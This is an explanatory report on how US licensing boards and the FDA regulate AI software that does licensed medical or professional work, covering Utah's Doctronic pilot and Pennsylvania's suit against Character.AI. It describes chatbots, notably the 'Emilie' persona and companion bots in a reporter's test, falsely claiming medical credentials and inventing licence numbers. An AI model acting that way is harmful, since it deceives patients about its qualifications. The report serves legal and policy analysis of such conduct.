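# When AI performs licensed professional work: which regulator takes over

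## Licensing people and approving products: two ways to regulate work

Governments control risky work in two main ways. Occupational licensing reserves certain work for people who have shown that they can do it. A licensing board (for lawyers, usually the courts and the bar) admits them, oversees them and can expel them. Under product regulation, a public body controls whether and how a company may sell a product. In American health care, that body is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews products from pacemakers to programs that read scans. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does some work that requires people to have a licence, such as deciding on a treatment or drafting a contract, but legislators designed neither system for a product that does a professional's job.

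When a prescription for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, runs out after some years of use, a doctor ordinarily decides whether to renew it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in a letter to the state's AI office, wrote that every renewal requires clinical judgment: someone has to reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works. Doctronic, a company that offers AI health advice and telehealth visits, described renewal less strictly. Its proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), says that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. Either way, a doctor signs the renewal and is normally responsible for any problems the patient has, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting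 with a new role for AI* (2026). The patient can sue the doctor or complain to the licensing board, which can take away the doctor's licence.

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to ask Doctronic's software, instead of a doctor, to renew a prescription. The software checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, looks up the current prescription in a pharmacy database and asks about symptoms and other medicines. If nothing looks wrong, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Lisinopril is on its list of permitted drugs. Doctors were still reviewing every order in July, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

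It is harder to say who is accountable when the software renews a prescription. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce certain licensing rules against this use of the software as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. Nor will it enforce them against a doctor whose only part in the renewal is to be the named prescriber, so a renewal can carry a doctor's name without exposing that doctor to discipline for it. The company is "fully responsible" for operating the system, and a patient who is harmed keeps every legal remedy. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not worked out whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor would, mostly because nobody has brought them the question. The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorized any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives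 would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

### How licensing works

Licensing starts with a statute that defines the work. Every US state has a medical practice act, which sets the requirements for practising medicine and empowers a board to enforce them, according to the *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*, published by the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards. A profession's scope of practice is the work that the law reserves for holders of its licence. A doctor's scope covers all of medicine, while nurses and physical therapists have narrower ones. Doing reserved work without the required licence is unauthorized practice, which is often a crime. Presenting oneself as a licensed professional without being one is a related offence called holding out, and it applies even if the person does none of the reserved work. In most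 states, even someone with a medical degree may not publicly claim to be a physician before a board has issued them a licence.

According to the FSMB's *About Physician Licensure*, a doctor seeking admission to the profession needs a medical degree, which usually takes four years after college, and at least one year of postgraduate training, though some states require two or three. Candidates also take a national examination in several parts, and many boards limit the number of attempts. To assess character and fitness, boards have applicants disclose their work history, malpractice judgments, criminal convictions and any health condition that might affect their practice. Staff verify diplomas, search a disciplinary data bank and sometimes call the applicant in for an interview. Lawyers face a similar review of character. Accountants and engineers also sit examinations and usually need supervised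 experience before they can hold a full licence.

At the end, the doctor gets a licence for medicine as a whole. State boards do not license by specialty, and no board tests how well a particular doctor renews a lisinopril prescription. Hospitals and specialty bodies add their own checks, but the licence rests on a judgment about a person, who then has to know when a case is beyond them.

Oversight continues for as long as the doctor practises. Doctors renew their licences every year or two, and nearly all states require continuing education. Patients can complain to the board, which investigates and can discipline the doctor. All of this oversight applies to people. In *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a talk to regulators, a lawyer at the FSMB gave the personal view that when a tool acts inside a professional's practice, the board has authority over the professional,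 but whether it also has authority over the tool depends on the statute.

### How product regulation works

A product regulator needs a definition of the product before it can act. The FDA has authority over software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Whether it does depends heavily on intended use, which is the purpose the maker gives the product, as shown by claims, design and circumstances. The definition excludes software for running a hospital's administration and some software that only informs a clinician's decision.

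For products that meet the definition, risk largely determines how much review they need before sale. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes three classes. Most Class I devices, the least risky, can go on sale without premarket review. Most Class II devices need a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical data from the maker. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them through the 510(k) route and the majority in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

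A manufacturer's duties continue after the first sale. It must register its premises, list the device and follow federal labelling rules. It must also run a quality system that covers design, manufacture and servicing. Since February 2026, the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has required that system to follow ISO 13485, an international standard, and FDA inspectors check that it does. When a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must report the incident.

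A recall is the last resort, but relabelling a device or adjusting its settings can count as one, and patients may be able to keep using the device, according to the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* A company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the agency within ten working days, under the rules in the FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*. The FDA then grades the hazard in the reverse order of device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious, with a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The agency can order a recall, but companies start nearly all of them.

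Medical boards consider a doctor's character but don't require trial data on their prescribing, while the FDA can require trial data for a device. Boards also expect doctors to keep learning, and most states require it. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, so many later changes require a new submission. Since 2022, federal law has let makers include a plan for certain changes in their original application. The FDA's approach works tolerably well for a program that reads one kind of scan. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that it fits generative AI badly, because a single model can interpret laboratory results, set doses and counsel patients, which is closer to a practitioner's range of work than a device's.

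### Where the American split came from

States began licensing practitioners before governments began approving products. Bressman describes the medical market of the late nineteenth century as chaotic, full of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. An 1882 West Virginia statute allowed three groups to practise medicine: graduates of a "reputable" medical college, people who had already practised in the state for ten years, and people who passed an examination before the Board of Health. Anyone else who practised risked a fine of 50 to 500 dollars, jail, or both. Dent had practised for only six years and held a diploma from an "eclectic" college in Cincinnati, which taught botanical medicine. The board decided that the college was not reputable and refused Dent a certificate. Dent kept practising, and a court imposed a 50-dollar fine.

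In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Dent's argument that the state had taken away his profession, a kind of property, without due process of law. Justice Stephen Field wrote that a state may protect its people from ignorance and incapacity as well as fraud, and that its requirements stand so long as they relate to the profession and a candidate can meet them by reasonable study. His main reason was that anyone may need a doctor, but "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that the doctor has, so patients must rely on the licence. The University of Oregon's *Tell Me Mohr*, which introduces a history of the case, describes the West Virginia act as the first effective medical licence law and the decision as constitutional approval for the making of a new profession.

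Congress regulated products, but for a long time it did little about devices. It put them under the FDA in 1938, after the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, assured worried doctors that the law would not interfere with their practice. In 1969 President Nixon asked Congress for minimum standards for devices, and the government set up an expert group, the Cooper Committee. According to the book chapter *The FDA*, the committee estimated that devices had caused 10,000 injuries over ten years, 731 of them fatal, and heart valves, pacemakers and intrauterine contraceptives accounted for most of the problems. *Fifty Years of the Medical Device Amendments* (Tarver, 2026) adds that alarm over one such contraceptive, the Dalkon Shield, spurred interest in legislation. The 1976 amendments introduced general review of devices before sale, creating the three risk classes and the main routes for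 that review.

Congress did not write protection for doctors' use of devices into device law until 1997, in 21 U.S.C. 396, *Practice of medicine* (2024). Under that section, the federal food and drug act does not "limit or interfere with the authority of a health care practitioner" to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. A surgeon may therefore use a device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed. However, the FDA keeps its existing powers to restrict a device's sale, distribution and labelling, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses still applies. The section does not mention drugs, for which the FDA's restraint rests on legislative history and long practice.

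Section 396 protects a practitioner's decision to use a device that is already lawfully on the market, but it does not authorize anyone to market a device. Where software itself makes the treatment decision, there may be no practitioner whose authority the section could protect.

### The same question in four professions

Medicine has a licensing board on one side and a dedicated product regulator on the other. Law, accounting and engineering have only the first.

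| Profession | Who licenses | Main reserved acts and titles | Product regulator for software doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | State medical boards | Diagnosing, treating and prescribing; the title of physician | The FDA, if the software meets the definition of a device |
| Law | State courts, usually with the bar | Representing others in court and giving legal advice on their particular case; the title of attorney | None; consumer-protection law and the courts |
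| Accounting | State boards of accountancy | Audit opinions and similar assurance on financial statements; the title of certified public accountant | None; consumer-protection law and the courts |
| Engineering | State engineering boards | Engineering work that affects public safety, including sealing plans; the title of professional engineer | None dedicated to it; consumer-protection law and the courts |

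Other regulators oversee related work. Federal bodies oversee the auditors of listed companies, and aviation authorities certify the aircraft that engineers design. But they regulate the audit firm or the finished aircraft, and a company can sell general accounting or design software without first proving to anyone that it works. Consumer-protection law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, but like lawsuits by injured customers, it mostly operates after the sale. If a licensing board's power covers only the human professional, then in these three professions no public body examines the software before people rely on it.

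### The case against licensing

Economists have long objected that licensing restricts the supply of services, raises prices and protects existing licence holders. A dispute over teeth whitening in North Carolina is good evidence for this. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board. When salons and mall kiosks began to offer whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the sellers and their suppliers to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held, in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission*, that a board controlled by active market participants has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

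Medical boards typically consist of practising members of the profession and some members of the public. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has listed among its achievements helping to introduce bills in Congress to protect licensing boards from antitrust damages. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template underlies many of the state bills to license AI medical services, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers.

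Some of the doctors who object may stand to lose business, but that does not make the dangers they describe any smaller. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, pointed out to Perrone that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. The teeth-whitening case is a strong argument against letting incumbents alone decide how far their monopoly extends. It is a much weaker argument against having any check on competence, because, as Field points out, most patients cannot tell a good practitioner from a bad one. They also cannot tell whether a chatbot has asked the right questions before it renews a prescription.

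## When software is said to practise medicine without a licence

A medical board can suspend a doctor's licence, but to act against someone without one, it has to go to court and argue that they are doing work the law reserves for doctors or pretending to be a doctor. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's board brought such a case against a software company, Character Technologies. The marketing-news site PPC Land described the suit as the first known case of a state medical licensing authority using its practice statute against an AI platform.

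### Practising medicine and claiming a licence

A human impostor usually commits both unauthorized practice and holding out, because patients would not come without the false credentials. Software can easily do one without the other. Suppose a chatbot says it is not a doctor, then asks about a user's chest pain, names a likely cause and recommends a drug. It has claimed no licence, but if an unlicensed person had held the same conversation, a board might well call it practice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a lawsuit over the advice itself, which allegedly led the pastor to delay care until a massive pulmonary embolism. A chatbot can also give a false licence number without offering any medical advice.

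How often chatbots claim a licence seems to depend on the product. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter from the newsroom Spotlight PA gave chatbots lists of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five companion and role-playing sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked for one. Under the same circumstances, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed. The test was small, but it suggests that developers can prevent most false claims to a licence if they try.

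Preventing software from practising medicine is harder, because nobody has clearly defined what counts as practice. The law firm Cooley (2026) contrasts generic tips for managing stress with asking about symptoms and then offering a diagnosis or treatment. Many ordinary health questions fall between the two. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act doesn't help much, because its definition of medicine, read literally, covers a fitness coach. The Act defines medicine as the art and science of curing disease and preserving health, with or without drugs, and excludes only healing by spiritual means or prayer.

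The Act is more precise about holding out, which means presenting oneself as authorized to practise medicine. According to Cooley, it prohibits practising medicine, purporting to practise it, and presenting oneself as authorized to do so, whether by using a title or in any other way. A board can therefore win a case without proving that anyone received medical care.

### The investigator and "Emilie"

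Character.AI, the company's platform, lets users create chatbot characters and publish them for other people to talk to. When the Pennsylvania Department of State sued, users had created more than eighteen million, according to its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). A department investigator working in Harrisburg opened a free account with a government email address, created a character to use in conversations and searched for "psychiatry". The search returned many characters, including one called "Emilie", whose description read: "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

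The investigator wrote of feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and asked whether the investigator wanted to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help. It replied that technically it could, as this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, to have practised for seven years and to be fully registered with the British medical regulator. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid licence number for a doctor in the state.

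Users had interacted with "Emilie" about 45,500 times by April 17, 2026. The complaint does not specify whether an interaction is a whole conversation or a single message, and it offers no evidence of how many users believed what they read. The figure indicates that the character was popular, which matters for the scale of any risk, but not how many people were deceived. PPC Land nonetheless treats it as 45,500 occasions on which real people engaged with a supposed medical professional.

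The board asked the Commonwealth Court, a state court, for a preliminary injunction and a final order to stop the company, but not for damages, according to Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). In the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, the governor's office said it wanted to stop companion bots "from posing as licensed professionals and providing medical advice". These are separate offences, and the evidence is much stronger for the first. The complaint quotes a direct, false claim to a licence. For the second, it cites a mention of depression and an offer of an assessment, but no prescription or settled diagnosis. The offer could still be enough, since the Act also forbids an "attempt to offer to practice" medicine.

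### Is a chatbot's conversation the company's conduct?

To win, the board needs four premises:

1. The Act applies to any "person" who lacks a licence.
2. Character Technologies is a person in the legal sense.
3. The words that "Emilie" produced are the company's conduct.
4. Those words amount to practising medicine or to holding out.

Character Technologies would find it hard to dispute that the Act applies to it. The section on injunctions covers "any person", and Pennsylvania's general rules for interpreting statutes count corporations as persons. The court doesn't have to decide whether a chatbot could be a person, because the defendant is the company that runs it. The remedy is less suited to a company. According to PPC Land, a court that finds unlawful practice must forbid it until the offender obtains the proper licence. A corporation can't attend medical school to qualify for one,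 so the order would in effect be permanent.

The drafting may leave a gap, because the injunction section refers to unlawful "practice" while the prohibitions on holding out appear in a different section. The Pennsylvania Department of State connects the two sections by presenting the second as the definition of unauthorized practice. If the court rejected that reading, the board would have to rely on the offer of an assessment, which is the weaker part of its evidence.

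A Character.AI spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that users create the characters on the site (*Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*). This raises the question of why the company should answer for "Emilie" if a user invented the character. The board alleges that the company practised medicine "by allowing" a character to hold itself out as a doctor. Allowing this connects the company to the conduct less closely than doing it would, and a landlord does not practise medicine by renting an office to a fake doctor.

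But the company also supplied the language model that wrote the replies. According to the allegations, the public description of "Emilie" consisted of a job title and a premise for a scene, and the details about London, the seven years and the Pennsylvania licence emerged in answers to the investigator's questions. The Replika conversation that White describes is similar. That chatbot at first declined to give advice and recommended a health-care provider. After the reporter told it that it was a doctor, it made up a licence number when asked for one.

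The complaint does not identify who created "Emilie" or what private instructions the creator gave it. The board's position is much stronger if the model invented the licence number than if the creator typed it in, because then the company would look more like a host of somebody else's lie. Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property lawyer quoted by PPC Land, asked whether the company designed its product in a way that foreseeably allowed this or whether one customized bot went wrong. The many search results for "psychiatry" and the similar results on other role-playing sites make an isolated fault less likely.

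The same facts bear on whether Character Technologies is immune under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget predicted that the company would rely on Section 230. If the immunity applied, it would defeat the board's suit, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law.

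However, the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A user probably wrote the description "Doctor of psychiatry", so the company has a good claim to immunity for displaying those words, but a much weaker one for a licence number that its own model composed. The company could argue that the model is a neutral tool that merely elaborates on what users ask for, but that argument works better for a word processor than for a system that supplies the unlawful detail itself. The US Supreme Court has not settled the question. In a non-binding remark during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection.

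**Fiction and disclaimers.** The company also argues that its characters are fictional, and that a disclaimer in every chat reminds users they are not talking to a real person and should not rely on the character for professional advice. The law firm Dechert reports the resulting argument that a user who has read such a warning cannot reasonably claim to have relied on the information.

Reliance would matter in a suit for damages, but Pennsylvania is asking for an injunction, and under the Act the board need not show that anyone was injured. The company therefore needs to argue about what the chatbot's statements meant, rather than whether anyone relied on them. Actors who play surgeons on television do not hold themselves out as surgeons, because everyone understands the scene as a performance. Some of the evidence supports this reading of "Emilie". The description assigned users the role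 of patient, as a script might, and the investigator entered the conversation through a character created for the purpose.

The question about Pennsylvania strains the comparison. A user who asks whether a psychiatrist has a licence in the user's own state may be trying to step outside the story and check. An honest answer would have been no, but the chatbot gave the kind of number people use to verify a real doctor. A general disclaimer elsewhere on the screen does not clearly cancel a specific answer to a direct question. Cooley adds that disclaimers can hurt a company by showing that it knew about the law. The board therefore seems to have the stronger argument on holding out, but its case that the same conversation was medical practice is much weaker.

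### The case after the bankruptcy

The Commonwealth Court does not appear to have decided any of this. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor, but federal law exempts governments enforcing their regulatory powers. A suit for an injunction to protect the public fits that exemption better than a claim for money would. Still, states cannot assume the exemption applies. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* reports that a federal bankruptcy judge in Pennsylvania criticized New Jersey's attorney general for assuming that a different suit was exempt.

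State attorneys general tried to use the sale to get some of what the board had asked for. Two days after the filing, they gave the bankruptcy court a list of conditions for a buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they mentioned the Pennsylvania suit and wanted the buyer to remove characters that hold themselves out as doctors, therapists or attorneys. They had investigated chatbots posing as licensed professionals and had tried and failed to negotiate terms with the company before it went bankrupt.

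The nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia were not binding on their own. The standard contract that the company published for buyers in November included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The court could still impose such terms in its order approving the sale.

In December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform, its brand and its AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company intends to keep the service running and has promised to maintain its safety standards. A court hearing on the sale was due on December 7 and 8, and the sale was expected to close around December 31.

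A company that bought the platform free of old claims would still have to comply with the Medical Practice Act. But an injunction against Character Technologies might be of little use once another company owns the platform, and the board would probably have to add the buyer to the case or start a new one. "Emilie", or any character like it, can move to a new owner with its software intact, whereas a doctor who loses a licence can't pass the practice to a friend and carry on under the friend's name.

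### What other states forbid

Pennsylvania had no statute on AI in health care when it sued, so its board had to apply a law written for people. Other states have passed laws that mention AI directly. Some of these laws prohibit false claims, some prohibit the work itself, and a few do both, although news reports often describe them all as bans on AI therapy or AI doctors.

| Law | Work covered | Claiming to be licensed | Doing the work |
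|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Health care | Forbidden, in advertising and in the software's own output | Not addressed |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | Mental health care | Forbidden to advertise or represent an AI as a qualified professional | Not addressed |
| Nevada AB 406 | Mental and behavioural health care | Forbidden | Forbidden for systems programmed specifically to provide it |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy | Forbidden to advertise AI therapy | Forbidden unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy |
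| Delaware HB 191 | Medicine, nursing and related professions | Forbidden to use protected titles | Forbidden for a "nonhuman entity" to practise medicine |
| New York S7263, as first drafted (not enacted) | Licensed professions, including law | Mentioned in the bill's title | Forbidden to give "substantive" advice that would be unauthorized practice by a human |

California's law, in force since January 2026, is the clearest about which regulator has authority. It extends existing rules on professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, and gives the relevant health licensing board jurisdiction over violations. A California board would therefore not have to argue that a general word like "person" covers a software company. But the law gives the board no power over a chatbot that gives poor medical advice while identifying itself as software.

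Illinois's 2025 law allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A company offering AI therapy directly to the public can break the law even if it truthfully states on every screen that no human is involved. Nevada's law is narrower on this point because it covers AI programmed for mental health care, which may not include a general-purpose chatbot that discusses depression.

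By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont alongside Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee. Such counts should be read with care. Tennessee's law, for example, stops a company from presenting an AI as a mental health professional, but a chatbot that isn't presented that way can still discuss a user's panic attacks.

Legislators had heard many warnings. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) had complained to attorneys general and mental health licensing boards in every state about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. Some states preferred to negotiate with developers, and Utah's pilots are the main example.

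New York's bill went furthest, because it covered many professions at once. Its sponsor presented it as a measure against chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, and observed that New York already forbids both practising without a licence and pretending to have one (Gonzalez 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*). But the early text prohibited substantive advice whether or not the chatbot impersonated anyone, according to Yolin (2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Clark (2026, *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*) reports that the Consumer Technology Association objected that this would prevent chatbots from giving basic information and expose operators to frivolous suits. The association speaks for companies that would have had to pay, but it had identified a real mismatch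 between the bill's stated aim and its wording.

An amended version removed private individuals' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. It also barred operators from avoiding liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. Dechert reported that the Senate passed it on May 26, 2026, but the legislative tracker LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists the bill as only introduced, with its last action a referral to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5. Neither source reports that it became law. New York did enact a ban in October on a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots when they interact with children, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

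### The free-speech objection

Medical advice is speech, so the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how states can regulate it. A First Amendment objection has less force against laws on false credentials. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so false statements have some protection. But the lead opinion distinguished laws against fraud and against impersonating officials. Falsely claiming a medical licence on a commercial platform is closer to fraud or impersonation than to lying about a medal.

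Laws that forbid advice are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered California's rules for pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, and unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence. The Court ruled five to four that both requirements were probably unconstitutional. It refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection, but said states could still regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech, as malpractice law does. Courts must therefore decide whether a piece of advice is conduct or speech, which is difficult when it comes from a chatbot that only produces text.

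In *Upsolve v. James*, the nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection suits. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the state from prosecuting them, ruling that its ban on practising law without a licence restricted speech because of its content and could not pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. An appeals court set that ruling aside in September 2025. It agreed that the ban restricted speech but considered it content-neutral, and told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a state must show that its law serves an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

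This test is workable for chatbots. A state can argue, as Justice Field did in 1889, that patients cannot judge medical competence for themselves. That is a good reason to restrict software that diagnoses and prescribes, but not to stop a chatbot from explaining what a blood-pressure reading means. A law that prohibited both would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

The Supreme Court gave speech stronger protection in *Chiles v. Salazar* in March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged a state ban on therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the ban regulated speech based on viewpoint when applied to Chiles's talk therapy, and that the lower courts should have examined it much more strictly.

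The decision doesn't abolish licensing. Chiles had a licence and did not ask the Court to let unlicensed people practise. Colorado's law also favoured one viewpoint, since it allowed counselling that affirmed a minor's identity. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate opinion, thought that a law restricting therapists' speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise a different and harder question. The Illinois ban on AI therapy is closer to that kind of law, because it applies whatever the software advises. But after *Chiles*, Illinois can no longer assume that a court will treat talk therapy only as conduct.

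All of this assumes that a chatbot's output counts as someone's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did at that early stage of a wrongful-death suit against Character Technologies, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The company would also have difficulty combining its defences. Under Section 230, it would argue that the words of "Emilie" came from somebody else. Claiming those words as its own protected expression would help the board prove that they were the company's conduct.

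## When medical software is a device the FDA regulates

Pennsylvania's medical board had to show that Character Technologies practised medicine or claimed a licence to do so. The FDA can regulate software without showing either, as long as the software is a medical device. A program can be a device even if it tells every user that it is not a doctor. But much of the software that helps doctors choose a treatment is not a device, because Congress excluded it from the definition in 2016.

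### The definition and the maker's intent

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, a device is an instrument, machine, "contrivance" or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Anything that works mainly through chemical action in the body, or through the body's metabolism, is not a device, which separates devices from drugs. The list of objects does not mention software, but the definition excludes certain "software functions", which Congress would have had no reason to do if software could never be a device.

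Because the exclusions apply to functions, a single product can be partly a device. If hospital software both sends bills and reads X-rays, the FDA regulates only the X-ray function.

Federal regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. According to the eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the online text of the rule, the FDA can infer that intent from what those people say, from the product's design and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) explains that promotional claims used to be central, but that since the 2021 revision the FDA can establish an intended use without any. If a company sells a "text analyser" with one box for symptoms and another for the likely diagnosis, the boxes are evidence that the company intends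 it for diagnosis.

If a company knows that people use its product for a purpose it never advertised, the rule also lets the FDA consider that knowledge as evidence that the company intended the use. But when health care providers use a device in a new way, and the FDA has already authorized the device or exempted it from review, the company's knowledge isn't enough by itself to show intent. This exception doesn't cover a company whose unauthorized chatbot answers patients' medical questions.

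A product's intended use can also change on its way to the customer. Under the same rule, a distributor or seller who intends a different use from the original maker's must supply new labelling for that use. A start-up that builds a symptom checker on another company's language model may therefore be selling a device, even if the model's developer never intended to make one.

### Wellness software

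FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists the five categories of software that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded from the definition of a device. Three are administrative software, electronic medical records, and programs that store, transfer or display data from devices. The fourth is general wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The fifth is some clinical decision support software, which informs a clinician's decision.

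The FDA's broader wellness policy also covers low-risk hardware, and the agency loosened it on January 6, 2026. It had earlier sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wearable estimates blood pressure. The agency argued that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the product was a device whatever WHOOP called it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, write that the new policy undoes the core of the letter. A non-invasive product may now estimate blood pressure or blood glucose if it is solely for wellness, does not guide treatment and does not substitute for an authorized device. If its numbers look like clinical values, the maker must have validated them.

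Such a product may suggest seeing a health care professional, but it may not say that the reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, and users seem unlikely to benefit from advice to see a doctor that doesn't explain why. The policy does allow some generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, a diabetes technology company, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024. The feature turns users' data into personal wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

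### Four criteria for clinical decision support

Software that advises on diagnosis or treatment can't use the wellness exclusion. It can still escape the device definition under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the federal food and drug act if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system.
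2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

In its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA explains how it interprets the criteria. The guidance is not binding, but it shows companies what to expect.

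Under the rule on images and signals, the FDA still regulates the kind of software it has long reviewed, such as programs that read CT scans or heart tracings. The agency also applies the rule to ordinary photographs if software analyses them for a medical purpose, so a chatbot that examines a phone picture of a mole does not qualify for the exclusion. Whether measurements count as a pattern depends largely on how often someone takes them. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, five consecutive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern.

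Medical information includes symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and drug labels. Software may therefore read a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. Until 2026 the FDA limited information about a patient to the kind that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. It now accepts other information too, if "well-understood and accepted sources" such as peer-reviewed research support its relevance to care. This requirement is still awkward for machine learning, which is often useful because it finds patterns nobody had recognized. If a model predicted relapses from the wording of patients' messages, its maker might struggle to find a guideline that supports the relevance of wording.

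Patient-facing software fails the criterion about health care professionals. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer care. The exclusion from federal product regulation therefore depends on state licensing. Congress could leave some advice unreviewed because the person receiving it is trained to judge it, and because a board can discipline that person for using it badly. Patients don't have that training, and no board oversees them. Software that gives its diagnosis directly to the patient fails the criterion even if it diagnoses better than most doctors.

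Software that fails this criterion doesn't always undergo FDA review, because the agency leaves some low-risk devices alone under other policies. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), early drafts of the guidance proposed the same treatment for certain patient-facing tools. The FDA dropped the proposal from the 2022 version and did not restore it in 2026.

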